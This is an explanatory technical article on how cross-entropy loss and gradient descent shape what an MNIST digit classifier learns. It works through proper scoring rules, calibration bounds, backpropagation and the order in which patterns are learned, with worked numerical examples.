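# How a loss function shapes what a classifier learns, and why a narrow training objective can produce general internal concepts

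## The digit classifier and what it is asked to do

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand. An engineer collects correctly labelled pictures and chooses a loss function, a formula that turns the program's output and the correct label into a single number, where lower is better. The engineer then runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until the loss is low.

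Reading handwritten digits is a standard first exercise in machine learning, and it is small enough to follow from start to finish. The loss scores the network's answers only on a finite set of training examples. Yet digit networks often develop what looks like a general internal notion of "a seven" or "a four", which also works on the handwriting of people who contributed no training examples.

### The images

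The usual source of digits is the MNIST dataset. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink.

The images come from two older collections at NIST, the American standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in one, which NIST intended for training. High-school students wrote the digits in the other, which NIST intended for testing, and theirs were much messier. A program trained on the first collection and tested on the second would make some of its errors because the writers were different. LeCun and colleagues didn't want their results to depend on that difference, so they built both the training set and the test set from equal shares of the two collections.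 They also made sure that no writer had digits in both sets.

A good score on the MNIST test set shows that a network can classify digits written by new people from the same mixture of Census employees and students. It shows little about how the network handles any other kind of change, because the dataset's makers deliberately removed the one large difference between the original training and test data. The test set also has fewer writers than its 10,000 images might suggest. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images back to their writers and found that 4,999 of them came from only 48 Census employees, whose very clean digits add little to the total error.

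The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that researchers now widely regard MNIST as too easy, since the best models classify all but a few pathological test images correctly. This is mostly an advantage for studying what a loss function does, because training takes seconds and people can read essentially every digit, so the correct answer is rarely in dispute.

### The network

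A simple linear classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each of the image's 784 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight stays the same whatever surrounds the pixel, but what a bright pixel means depends on its neighbours, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* explains with pictures of clothing. In LeCun and colleagues' list of MNIST results, a linear classifier of this sort gets 12.0% of the test images wrong.

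Putting a layer of intermediate units between the pixels and the answer helps a great deal. The same list has a network with 800 such units at 1.6%. The network to keep in mind from here on is smaller. It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, and it appears in a teaching notebook, Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch*. Its whole computation fits in two lines:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

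z = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the image as a list of 784 numbers. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant (its bias), and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last step, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, stops the two layers from being equivalent to a single weighted sum. The ten numbers in z are the logits, the network's raw scores, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest logit.

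The 128 numbers in h are the hidden layer's activations. They are a representation of the image, which means the list of activations that a layer produces for an input. The hidden layer is the last layer before the logits, so h is also the last-layer representation, and the network computes the logits from it without using the pixels again. The network has 101,770 adjustable weights and biases, nearly all of them between the pixels and the hidden layer.

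### One image through the network

The first image in the MNIST training set is a 5. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, prints what happens to it in its beginners' tutorial, on a network with the same layer sizes. (The tutorial adds dropout, a device that switches off a random fifth of the hidden activations at each training step and does nothing afterwards.)

Before training, the weights are random. The network receives the image as 784 pixel values, which the program has divided by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and outputs ten logits between −0.63 and 0.68. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The highest probability, 0.163, goes to the digit 0, and the lowest, 0.044, goes to 5, the correct answer. The loss for this image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class,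 or 3.12. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so these random weights happen to do slightly worse on this image than uniform guessing.

Training then repeats one small operation. For every weight, the program works out the derivative of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little while the others stayed put. It then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction,

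w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. In practice each step uses the average loss over a small random batch of images, 32 at a time in both tutorials. Getting 101,770 derivatives sounds expensive, but there is a cheap way, backpropagation, which runs the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers. As Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, explains, it reuses the quantities from the forward computation, and so it delivers every derivative for about the cost of a few ordinary runs of the network.

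After five passes through the 60,000 training images, using a refined version of this rule, the TensorFlow network classifies 97.8% of the test images correctly. It now assigns its answers probabilities close to 1. For the first test image, it gives 7 a probability of 0.99995. Its least certain answer among the first five images is a 4, with a probability of 0.9945. Nearly all of the remaining probability goes to 9, a digit that people also confuse with 4.

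The need for a test set is clearest when training data are scarce. The Calvin University notebook uses only 1,000 MNIST images, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Within about thirty passes through the training set, the network classifies all 800 training images correctly, but its final accuracy on the 200 test images is 89.5%. The test loss rises from 0.50 early in training to 0.70 at the end, while the training loss, which is used to adjust the weights, falls to 0.007. The rising test loss means the network is becoming more confident in its mistakes on new digits.

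### What the loss leaves open

The training loss is an average over a fixed list of images. Each image contributes one term, which depends only on the image's label and the ten logits the network outputs for it.

The loss contains no term for the hidden layer. The 128 activations affect it only through the logits, so any two hidden layers that produce the same logits get the same loss. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the logits unchanged, as does doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights going out. The same is true of larger differences. A hidden layer that sorts images neatly by digit would get the same loss as one that encodes a jumble of quirks specific to the training images, if their logits agreed on those images.

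The loss also has no term for images outside the training set. A program that stored the 60,000 training images, returned the correct label for each with full confidence, and answered "0" to everything else would have a training loss of zero, the lowest possible. It would be useless for classifying new images, but its errors on them would not affect the loss.

Pareschi shows that this looseness predates neural networks. When a formula has more coefficients than there are data points, infinitely many exact fits can exist, and the interesting question is which one the fitting method picks. The choice may depend on an added penalty, the iterative procedure, or when that procedure stops. His result applies to formulas that are linear in their coefficients, which a network is not, but the Calvin network is plainly in a similar position, with 101,770 adjustable numbers and 800 training images.

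In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made backpropagation famous, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) defined the error over a "fixed, finite set" of cases. They pointed out that the task does not specify the states of the hidden units, so the learning procedure has to determine what those units represent. In one example, they trained a network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with the same family tree. The network received a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt) and had to supply the other person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's generation or branch of the family. After the network was trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts, one hidden unit tracked a person's generation, another the branch of the family and another the nationality. The network also answered the four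 missing facts correctly.

Four held-out facts are a weak test, and the family trees were more regular than handwriting. But the pattern still needs explaining, because the network learned a generation unit even though any arrangement that gave the right 100 answers would have met the training objective. With digits, likewise, gradient descent could in principle end at any function that fits the training images, including absurd ones like the lookup program. Given 60,000 images, it ends at one that correctly classifies about 98% of digits written by people whose handwriting was not in the training set.

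### Three things "it has learned digits" can mean

People who say a network has learned the concept of a digit may be making any of three claims. Researchers test these claims separately because one can be true of a network when another is false.

The weakest claim is that digit identity can be read from the network's representations, meaning that some simple rule can recover the digit from the 128 activations alone. *Feedforward Deep Networks*, a 2015 textbook draft, illustrates this with a hidden layer of 100 units that rearranges MNIST images so that a linear output layer can separate the ten classes much more easily. The test score already establishes the claim for the small network above, because the logits are a linear function of the activations, so 97.8% accuracy means that a linear rule reads the digit correctly from h on 97.8% of the test images. But this claim is easy to satisfy.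 A linear rule applied to the raw pixels is right 88% of the time, going by the figure in LeCun and colleagues' list, and nobody would say that the pixels themselves contain a concept. It is more reasonable to speak of an internal concept only where the property can be read from the representation and the network's output also depends on it. A network with one hidden layer meets the second condition almost automatically, but checking it in a deeper network takes a separate experiment.

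A stronger claim is that the network still classifies digits correctly under ordinary changes, such as different handwriting, a noisy scan or another source of images. The mildest test of this uses 50,000 digits that MNIST's makers prepared for testing but never distributed. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed those images and used them to test LeNet-5, a classic digit network that scans an image with small reusable filters. Its error was 0.82% on the standard test set and 1.08% on the reconstructed digits. This is only slightly reassuring, because the reconstructed digits come from the same two collections and went through the same processing. The same paper reports that a rounding error leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. More worryingly, networks trained on properly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test, even though no human reader would notice the shift.

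The most demanding claim about a digit concept is that it withstands deliberate attack. A small demonstration in the Calvin University notebook tests this on a network that was trained on 800 examples and classified 179 of 200 new digits correctly. It takes one of those 179 images, computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, and shifts every pixel in that direction by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The digit looks almost the same to a person, but the network's answer changes. One image and a network trained on so few examples cannot show how common such failures are, but the accuracy score did not reveal this weakness. Calling a digit concept "robust" therefore means little without specifying whether it withstands ordinary changes or deliberate attack.

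## Writing the loss: what cross-entropy counts as good and bad

A digit classifier should get as few images wrong as possible, so the obvious loss is the share it gets wrong. This is called the zero-one loss because each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Engineers often report it, but they don't train on it, because gradient descent follows the loss's slope and the zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere.

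### Why accuracy gives no direction

Suppose the network receives an image of a 4 and outputs a logit of 3.0 for "4" and 2.2 for "9", with the other eight logits lower. A small change to one weight narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.799. The answer is still 4, so the zero-one loss for this image is still 0. The same is true of nearly every image at nearly every setting of the weights. Over 60,000 training images the error rate has only 60,001 possible values, so it cannot change gradually as the weights do. It stays constant until the top two logits for some image change places, then jumps. Its derivative is zero where it is constant and does not exist at the jumps. In the university lecture slides *CS375 Week 4*, Arnold gives this as the reason accuracy cannot serve as a loss function, and adds that accuracy gives no partial credit for being close.

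Searching for good weights without derivatives is also impractical. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising the zero-one loss directly is computationally intractable for many useful families of classifiers. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the error rate. They studied convex surrogates, for which every local minimum is a global minimum when the scores are linear in the weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, but a hidden layer makes it non-convex in the weights, so the digit network gets a usable slope but no guarantee of reaching the lowest loss.

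### From ten logits to one number

Cross-entropy is the name of the loss worked out earlier for the first training image: minus the logarithm of the softmax probability on the correct digit. In symbols, for logits z₀ to z₉, softmax gives digit k the probability

q_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉)).

The loss for an image whose correct label is y is then

loss = −ln q_y.

A problem with three classes and logits (2, 1, 0) is small enough to do by hand. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.408. It is 1.408 if the second class is correct and 2.408 if the third is. These losses differ by exactly 1 because the logits do. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, write the loss in a form that makes this plain, which for digits is

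loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), summing over the nine wrong digits k.

The loss depends only on the gaps between the correct logit and the others, so adding 5 to all ten logits doesn't change it. Doubling the logits widens those gaps. In a three-class case, doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) leaves the predicted class the same, but the loss falls to 0.143 if the first class is correct and rises to 4.143 if the third is.

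Some values are worth having in mind when reading a training log:

| Probability on the correct digit | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 (a uniform guess over ten digits) | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 |

Every tenfold drop in the probability assigned to the correct class adds 2.303 to the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single example therefore has no upper limit, whereas an error adds only 1 to the zero-one count.

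### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm follows from maximum likelihood, an old statistical principle that selects, from the available models, the one that made the observed data most probable. Arnold illustrates this with chess. One model gives player A a 50% chance of winning each game against B, and another gives A an 80% chance. A then wins all five games they play. The 50% model gave that outcome a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, while the 80% model gave it 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, so the 80% model predicted the results better.

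With digits, the data are the labels and the model is the network at some setting of its weights. The probability it gives to the entire list of n correct labels is a product with one factor per image:

q(y₁ | x₁) × q(y₂ | x₂) × … × q(y_n | x_n).

Multiplying assumes that the examples are independent, which is only roughly true when each writer contributed many digits. The product is also hopelessly small. A network that gave every one of 60,000 labels a probability of 0.9 would have a likelihood of about 10⁻²⁷⁴⁵, far below what a computer's ordinary number format can hold. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which weights come out best. Flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise, and dividing by n gives an average per image:

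−(1/n) Σ ln q(y_i | x_i).

This is the mean cross-entropy. Training on it is maximum-likelihood estimation under another name.

The derivation also implies that exponentiating the negative mean loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct labels. The Calvin University network's final test loss of 0.70 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.50, even though it classified nearly nine in ten images correctly. The mean is that low because the network was confidently wrong on a minority of images.

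### One confident mistake

Two imaginary classifiers show how much a single image can matter. Each gets 99 of 100 images right. The overconfident one gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 when it is right and one in a million when it is wrong. The cautious one gives the correct digit 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Their mean losses are

overconfident: (99 × 0.01005 + 13.816) / 100 = 0.148

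cautious: (99 × 0.10536 + 2.303) / 100 = 0.127.

The cautious classifier has the lower loss, although it assigns a lower probability to the correct label on every image it gets right. One misclassified image accounts for 93% of the overconfident classifier's total loss. The ranking reverses if both classifiers make that kind of mistake on fewer than about one image in 122.

The ranking of the two classifiers also depends on the loss. Mao and colleagues place cross-entropy in a family that includes the mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability assigned to the correct class. The overconfident classifier scores 0.020 on this measure and the cautious one 0.108, so their order flips. A single mistake can add at most 1, and a million-to-one mistake adds hardly more than a ten-to-one mistake. Someone could reasonably prefer this way of grading a digit reader. The argument for the logarithm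 concerns cases where the correct answer is uncertain.

### Why the true probabilities minimise the expected loss

Some scrawls could be a 4 or a 9. Suppose that among all images looking just like one such scrawl, the label is 4 in 70% of cases and 9 in 30%. Call these true probabilities p_k and the network's predictions q_k. The label varies from case to case, so the relevant quantity is the expected loss, −Σ p_k ln q_k. (Information theorists call this sum the cross-entropy between p and q, which is where the loss gets its name.) Adding and subtracting Σ p_k ln p_k splits it in two:

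−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true probabilities. It measures how ambiguous the image is, and no choice of q affects it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, and it can never be negative. The proof takes one line and uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1:

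Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k ≤ 0.

The sums run over the digits with p_k above zero, whose q_k add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only when q_k = p_k for every digit. The expected loss is therefore lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The idea came from weather forecasting. In 1950, Glenn Brier set out to find a scoring method that dishonest forecasters could not exploit, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected score by announcing 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,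 and Estimation*, apply the idea to estimation, using such rules as loss functions for fitting a model.

For the ambiguous scrawl, predicting 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 9 gives the minimum average cross-entropy, 0.611, which is the entropy of the labels. An even split gives 0.693. Predicting 0.99 for 4 and 0.01 for 9 gives 1.389, more than twice the minimum, even though "4" is the best single answer. With mean absolute error, by contrast, if the network gives 4 a probability of q and 9 the rest, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Training on it would therefore push the network toward complete certainty about an image that is a 9 three times in ten.

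Small errors in a predicted probability add more loss when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) gives the curvature of the two-class log loss as 1/(q(1 − q)), which implies that a tiny error near 0.98 adds about thirteen times as much loss as an error of the same size near 0.5.

Strict propriety determines where the lowest point is, but it does not determine how to rank two classifiers that both miss it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, in a two-class problem, Brier's squared-error rule would give the overconfident classifier 0.010 and the cautious one 0.018, so the overconfident one would rank higher.

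### Wrong labels

The same calculation applies to labelling errors. Suppose annotators mark 1% of clear 4s as 9s, at random. The expected loss on a clear 4 is then lowest, at 0.056, when the network gives 4 a probability of 0.99 and 9 a probability of 0.01. A network that gave 4 a probability of 0.9999 would be closer to the truth about the digit, but its expected loss would be 0.092. The p in the proof is the probability of the label, and nothing in the formula represents the digit the writer meant, so cross-entropy treats an ambiguous digit and a clear digit with unreliable labels the same way.

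Random mistakes at this rate leave 4 as the top answer, but systematic mistakes may not. If annotators labelled most 7s with a crossbar as 4s, "4" would be the loss-minimising answer for a crossed 7, and more data from the same annotators would not correct the error.

All of this concerns the expected loss, an average over every image and label the source could produce. In a finite training set, each exact arrangement of 784 pixels typically appears once, with one label, so the training loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to that label, even if it is wrong. Softmax reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite logits, so once a network classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss further. That is why the Calvin University network's training loss could keep falling after it had every training image right. A network with enough weights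 can also fit a 4 mislabelled as a 9 without giving sensible probabilities for any other 4.

### When a lower loss means fewer errors

People still judge digit classifiers mainly by their error rate, so it matters whether pushing down the surrogate pushes down the errors too. There is one simple guarantee. If the network answers incorrectly, some other digit has at least as much probability as the correct one, which means the correct one has at most 0.5. Every error therefore costs at least ln 2, or 0.693, and

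error rate ≤ mean cross-entropy / 0.693.

This holds on any set of images. For instance, a training loss of 0.007 means the classifier gets at most about 1% of the training images wrong. But the bound is loose. For the cautious classifier it is 18%, while the actual error rate is 1%.

A classifier with a lower loss can also make more errors. Suppose a classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 on the 95 of 100 images it gets right, and 0.4 on the five it gets wrong. Its mean loss is 0.095, lower than that of either the overconfident or the cautious classifier, but it makes five times as many mistakes.

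Theory can offer a guarantee near the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues derived it for two classes, assuming that the classifier can be any function. They compare how far the error rate is above the lowest achievable rate with how far the expected surrogate loss is above its own minimum. Driving the surrogate's excess to zero always drives the error's excess to zero if and only if the surrogate is what they call classification-calibrated. This means that whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score that favours the less likely class, or neither class, can never achieve the lowest expected loss.

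A convex loss that depends only on the score in favour of the correct class passes the test exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a score of zero. Two-class cross-entropy, which is ln(1 + exp(−s)) for a score s, passes because its slope at zero is −1/2. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex, always decreasing loss that fails because it has a kink at zero. It equals exp(−2s) for scores up to zero and exp(−s) above zero. When one class has a probability of 60% and the other 40%, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, so perfect training would leave the classifier undecided even though one class is clearly more likely.

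Ten digits and a network of fixed size need a further argument, which came much later. For cross-entropy with any number of classes, Mao and colleagues proved that

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy),

where each excess is now measured against the best that the given family of networks can do. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best. Getting within one point requires an excess of 0.00005. They also showed that the general form of the bound cannot be improved, so these demanding figures reflect the worst case and not a weak proof.

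The inequality holds without correction when the family contains the best possible predictor. Otherwise the bound includes an extra term called the minimizability gap. This is the difference between the lowest expected loss that a single network in the family can reach and the expected loss if the best network could be chosen separately for each image. For networks with 128 hidden units, this gap is not guaranteed to be zero. The bound also uses expected loss, which can be high even when training loss is low.

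In practice the error rate is often lower than these bounds require, because the right digit only needs to get the highest probability, even if that probability is inaccurate. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) also observe, in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, that a network trained with cross-entropy may classify well before it has learned the harder task of estimating the probabilities.

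### What receives the same loss

The loss on a single image depends only on the probability the network gives the correct digit. If the image is a 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.511 whether the remaining 0.4 all goes to 1 or is spread evenly over the other nine digits. Waghmare and Ziegel classify the log score as a local scoring rule for this reason. For the same probability of 7, confusing the image with a 1 gives the same loss as confusing it with an 8, even if one mistake has much worse consequences for whoever is reading the digits.

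Over many images, however, the split among the wrong digits does matter. If some 7s are hard to tell from 1s, then images resembling them will sometimes have the label 1, and a network that gave 1 almost no probability would have a high loss on those images. This is also why the proof covers all ten probabilities. So a network can learn that 7s resemble 1s more than they resemble 8s, even though each label gives only one digit.

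The hidden layer is freer still, though not completely free. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal break the expected cross-entropy into parts that show what the loss requires of it. With Y for the digit, X for the image and h for the last-layer representation, their result amounts to

expected loss = H(Y | X) + [I(Y; X) − I(Y; h)] + D.

H(Y | X) is the average ambiguity of the images, which no network can reduce. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, so the bracketed term is the information about the digit that the network loses between the pixels and the hidden layer. D is the average divergence between the best possible predictions from h and the output layer's predictions.

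A hidden layer that gave 4s and 9s identical activations would increase the bracketed term. If each digit makes up a tenth of the images, the network could do no better than an even guess between 4 and 9 on a fifth of the data, which adds 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.139, to the expected loss. A hidden layer that copied the pixels would lose no information, but it would increase D. The output layer can only take weighted sums of h, and weighted sums of raw pixels classify digits poorly, as the linear classifier showed. To reach the minimum, the hidden layer must keep the information about the digit and arrange it so that weighted sums can recover the probabilities.

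The formula does not determine the rest, such as whether the hidden layer also records the thickness of the pen. The loss does not determine a coordinate system either. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suppose that a small set of underlying features determines the digit in each image. They note that no one can identify this set uniquely from the data, because any smooth, reversible transformation of the features works equally well.

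Images of a kind that never occurs in the data have no effect on the loss, even with unlimited training data. In Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem for predictions that depend on an input, a strictly proper loss is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities "almost surely", meaning everywhere except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. If the source produces only handwritten digits, a letter K, a blank square and a photograph of a shoe all belong to that set. The network still classifies them as digits, because softmax turns any ten logits into ten probabilities that sum to one, and none of them stands for "not a digit". It could give the K a 0.999 probability of being a 4 or a 0.1 probability of being each digit, and its expected loss would be the same.

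## Training: how the loss changes the inner layers

Training adjusts the hidden layer's weights through their effect on the logits, even though the loss has no term for that layer. You can work through the numbers in a small example by hand.

### From the logits back to the pixels

With the softmax written out, the loss on an image whose correct digit is y is

loss = −z_y + ln(exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉)).

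The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is just q_k, the probability the network gives to digit k. The term −z_y contributes −1 for the correct digit and nothing for the others. So

∂loss/∂z_k = q_k − t_k,

where t_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. The derivative is the prediction minus the label.

For the three-class example with logits (2, 1, 0), the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the derivatives are (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. It lowers the second logit more than the third because the second class has more of the misplaced probability. The untrained TensorFlow network's first training image was a 5, and the network gave that class a probability of only 0.044. The derivative for that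 logit was therefore −0.956, close to its limit of −1.

The backward calculation starts with the output layer's weights. The loss's derivative with respect to the weight from hidden unit j to class k is (q_k − t_k)h_j, so a step adds a multiple of the image's activations to the correct class's weights and subtracts multiples of them from the other classes'.

To go one layer further back, take a hidden unit with outgoing weights (1, 0, −1), which raises the first logit, leaves the second alone and lowers the third. The derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is the weighted sum

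1 × (−0.335) + 0 × 0.245 + (−1) × 0.090 = −0.425.

Raising the activation by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.04. Training cannot set the activation directly, but it can change the unit's incoming weights. If the unit is active on this image, the derivative for the weight from pixel i is −0.425x_i. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.0425 to the weight from a fully inked pixel and nothing to the weight from a blank one. In other words, it adds a faint copy of the image to the unit's incoming weights, and the unit becomes more active on this image. (A unit that ReLU has set to zero gets no change from the image at all.)

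This step also changes the unit's weighted sum on a second image x′, by 0.0425 × Σ x_i x′_i plus 0.0425 from the bias, so the effect is larger when the two images share more ink. The change may or may not reduce the loss on x′. If x′ belongs to the third class and has the same logits, the derivative for the unit is 0.665 + 0.910 = 1.575, and a training step on x′ makes the unit less active by subtracting a scaled copy of x′ from the incoming weights. After many such steps, the incoming weights have grown mostly at pixels that are inked in first-class images and blank in third-class images. The unit now detects a feature that separates the two classes, although the loss has no term for detecting features.

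The summing also explains why weights for patterns shared by many images grow faster than weights for patterns found in only one. Suppose 1,000 training images of a 7 share a stroke across the top, and each has a stray speck in a different place. If each image pushes the unit about equally, the weight from a pixel in the stroke changes about 1,000 times as much as the weight from a pixel in one of the specks.

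The balance shifts during training because each image contributes less to the gradient as the network learns to classify it correctly. If the network assigns an ordinary 7 a probability of 0.99 for the correct label, the error on that label's logit is 0.01. If it assigns an unusual 7 a probability of only 0.05, the error is 0.95, as much as 95 of the ordinary 7s combined. Once the network has learned the common shapes, most of the remaining gradient therefore comes from exceptions, including mislabelled images.

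### Strong patterns first

This account is informal, but exact formulas give the order of learning for one simplified kind of network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a network with a hidden layer but no ReLU, trained with squared error. A single layer of weights can compute anything this network can, but the network trains differently because the weights into the hidden layer and the weights out of it multiply each other.

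They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Everything the network can learn then lies in one table, the average over the training set of each label multiplied by each input. For digits, each row of this table would be the average image of one digit, scaled by how common the digit is. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate patterns. Each pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength s. Let a be the weight the network puts on a pattern going into the hidden layer and b the weight coming out. From suitable starting weights, each pattern evolves on its own:

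τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and it ends at s. If a and b start out equal, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The value u grows slowly while it is tiny, speeds up as it increases, and levels off near s. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. If two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001, the stronger one is half learned after 1.33τ. By then the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final value, and it reaches halfway at 3.45τ.

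The network needs a hidden layer to learn patterns one after another. For comparison, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a formula for a network with a single layer of weights. By this formula, every pattern that starts from zero has reached the same fraction of its final strength at any given time, so none is learned before the others.

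In the later paper's main example, a network receives an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties. Only the two animals can move, while flying, swimming, bark and petals each belong to one item. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between a canary and a salmon, so it has a larger s and the network learns it sooner. In an earlier simulation, the hidden layer of a nonlinear network had followed the same sequence, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

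The digit network breaks every assumption of the theory. It uses ReLUs and cross-entropy loss, and neighbouring pixels in its inputs are strongly correlated. The theory also requires very small starting weights. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues did find that a nonlinear network learned one artificial task on nearly the predicted schedule, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

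*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions and explains the stages by how small networks are embedded in larger ones. Copying the hidden unit of a trained one-unit network and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies leaves the function unchanged. If the slope of the loss was zero before, it is still zero, but in the larger network such a point is usually a saddle, meaning that the loss decreases in some direction. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. A network with 128 hidden units can therefore behave for a while like a network with one or two. The loss stalls near a saddle until the weights of some units diverge, then drops as the network starts using one more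 effective unit.

"Simple" here means having few effective units, so a ReLU network learns functions with few kinks before functions with many. The embedding result covers most common architectures, but Zhang and colleagues worked out the dynamics in detail only for networks that are linear or quadratic in their first-layer weights. They also note that the same architecture can learn without plateaus if it starts from different initial weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for deep ReLU networks that start with small weights. Along the best route away from the starting point, a single direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. So a digit network started from ordinary random weights may well show no stages, even if it learns strong patterns sooner than weak ones.

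*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports the closest test on digits. The researchers added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so that either the handwriting or the pixel was enough to predict the label. They trained a convolutional network with cross-entropy, then tested it on images whose pixel pointed to the wrong digit. Under stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method that uses small random batches, the network relied only on the handwriting for a long time before it began to use the pixel. Under Muon, a newer optimiser that gives every direction of a weight update the same size, the network learned to use both much earlier, and by the end the pixel had more influence than the handwriting. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, stochastic gradient descent lost its advantage, as one would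 expect if it favours the stronger pattern.

Both optimisers used the same loss and images, but the networks learned different things. A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows why this could matter for general concepts. A small linear network had to map four numbers to four fixed outputs. It had seven input codes for the numbers and seven output layers, all connected through one shared hidden layer. Training used only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and output layer. The network trained with gradient descent was also right on the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four dimensions, the number the task needs. A simplified form of Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest. Both experiments use toy tasks, but they suggest that learning patterns one after another can lead a network to one shared solution instead of memorising many separate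 ones.

Outside the linear theory, it is less clear what makes a pattern "strong". *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, summarises work by Refinetti and colleagues, who found that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then how inputs vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. The paper also raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these happen to be the ones simple statistics describe. For digits, both accounts predict much the same order, so watching a network learn digits would not show which is correct.

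### After the last training error

The Calvin University network's training loss kept falling after it had every training image right, because larger logits still lowered it. In the three-class example, with the first class correct and the logits doubled repeatedly, the loss and the derivative both shrink but never reach zero:

| Logits | Loss | Derivative for the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.408 | −0.335 |
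| (4, 2, 0) | 0.143 | −0.133 |
| (8, 4, 0) | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| (16, 8, 0) | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |

The easiest way to get larger logits is to make the weights larger. The weights keep growing, at an ever slower pace, unless something limits them, such as weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step.

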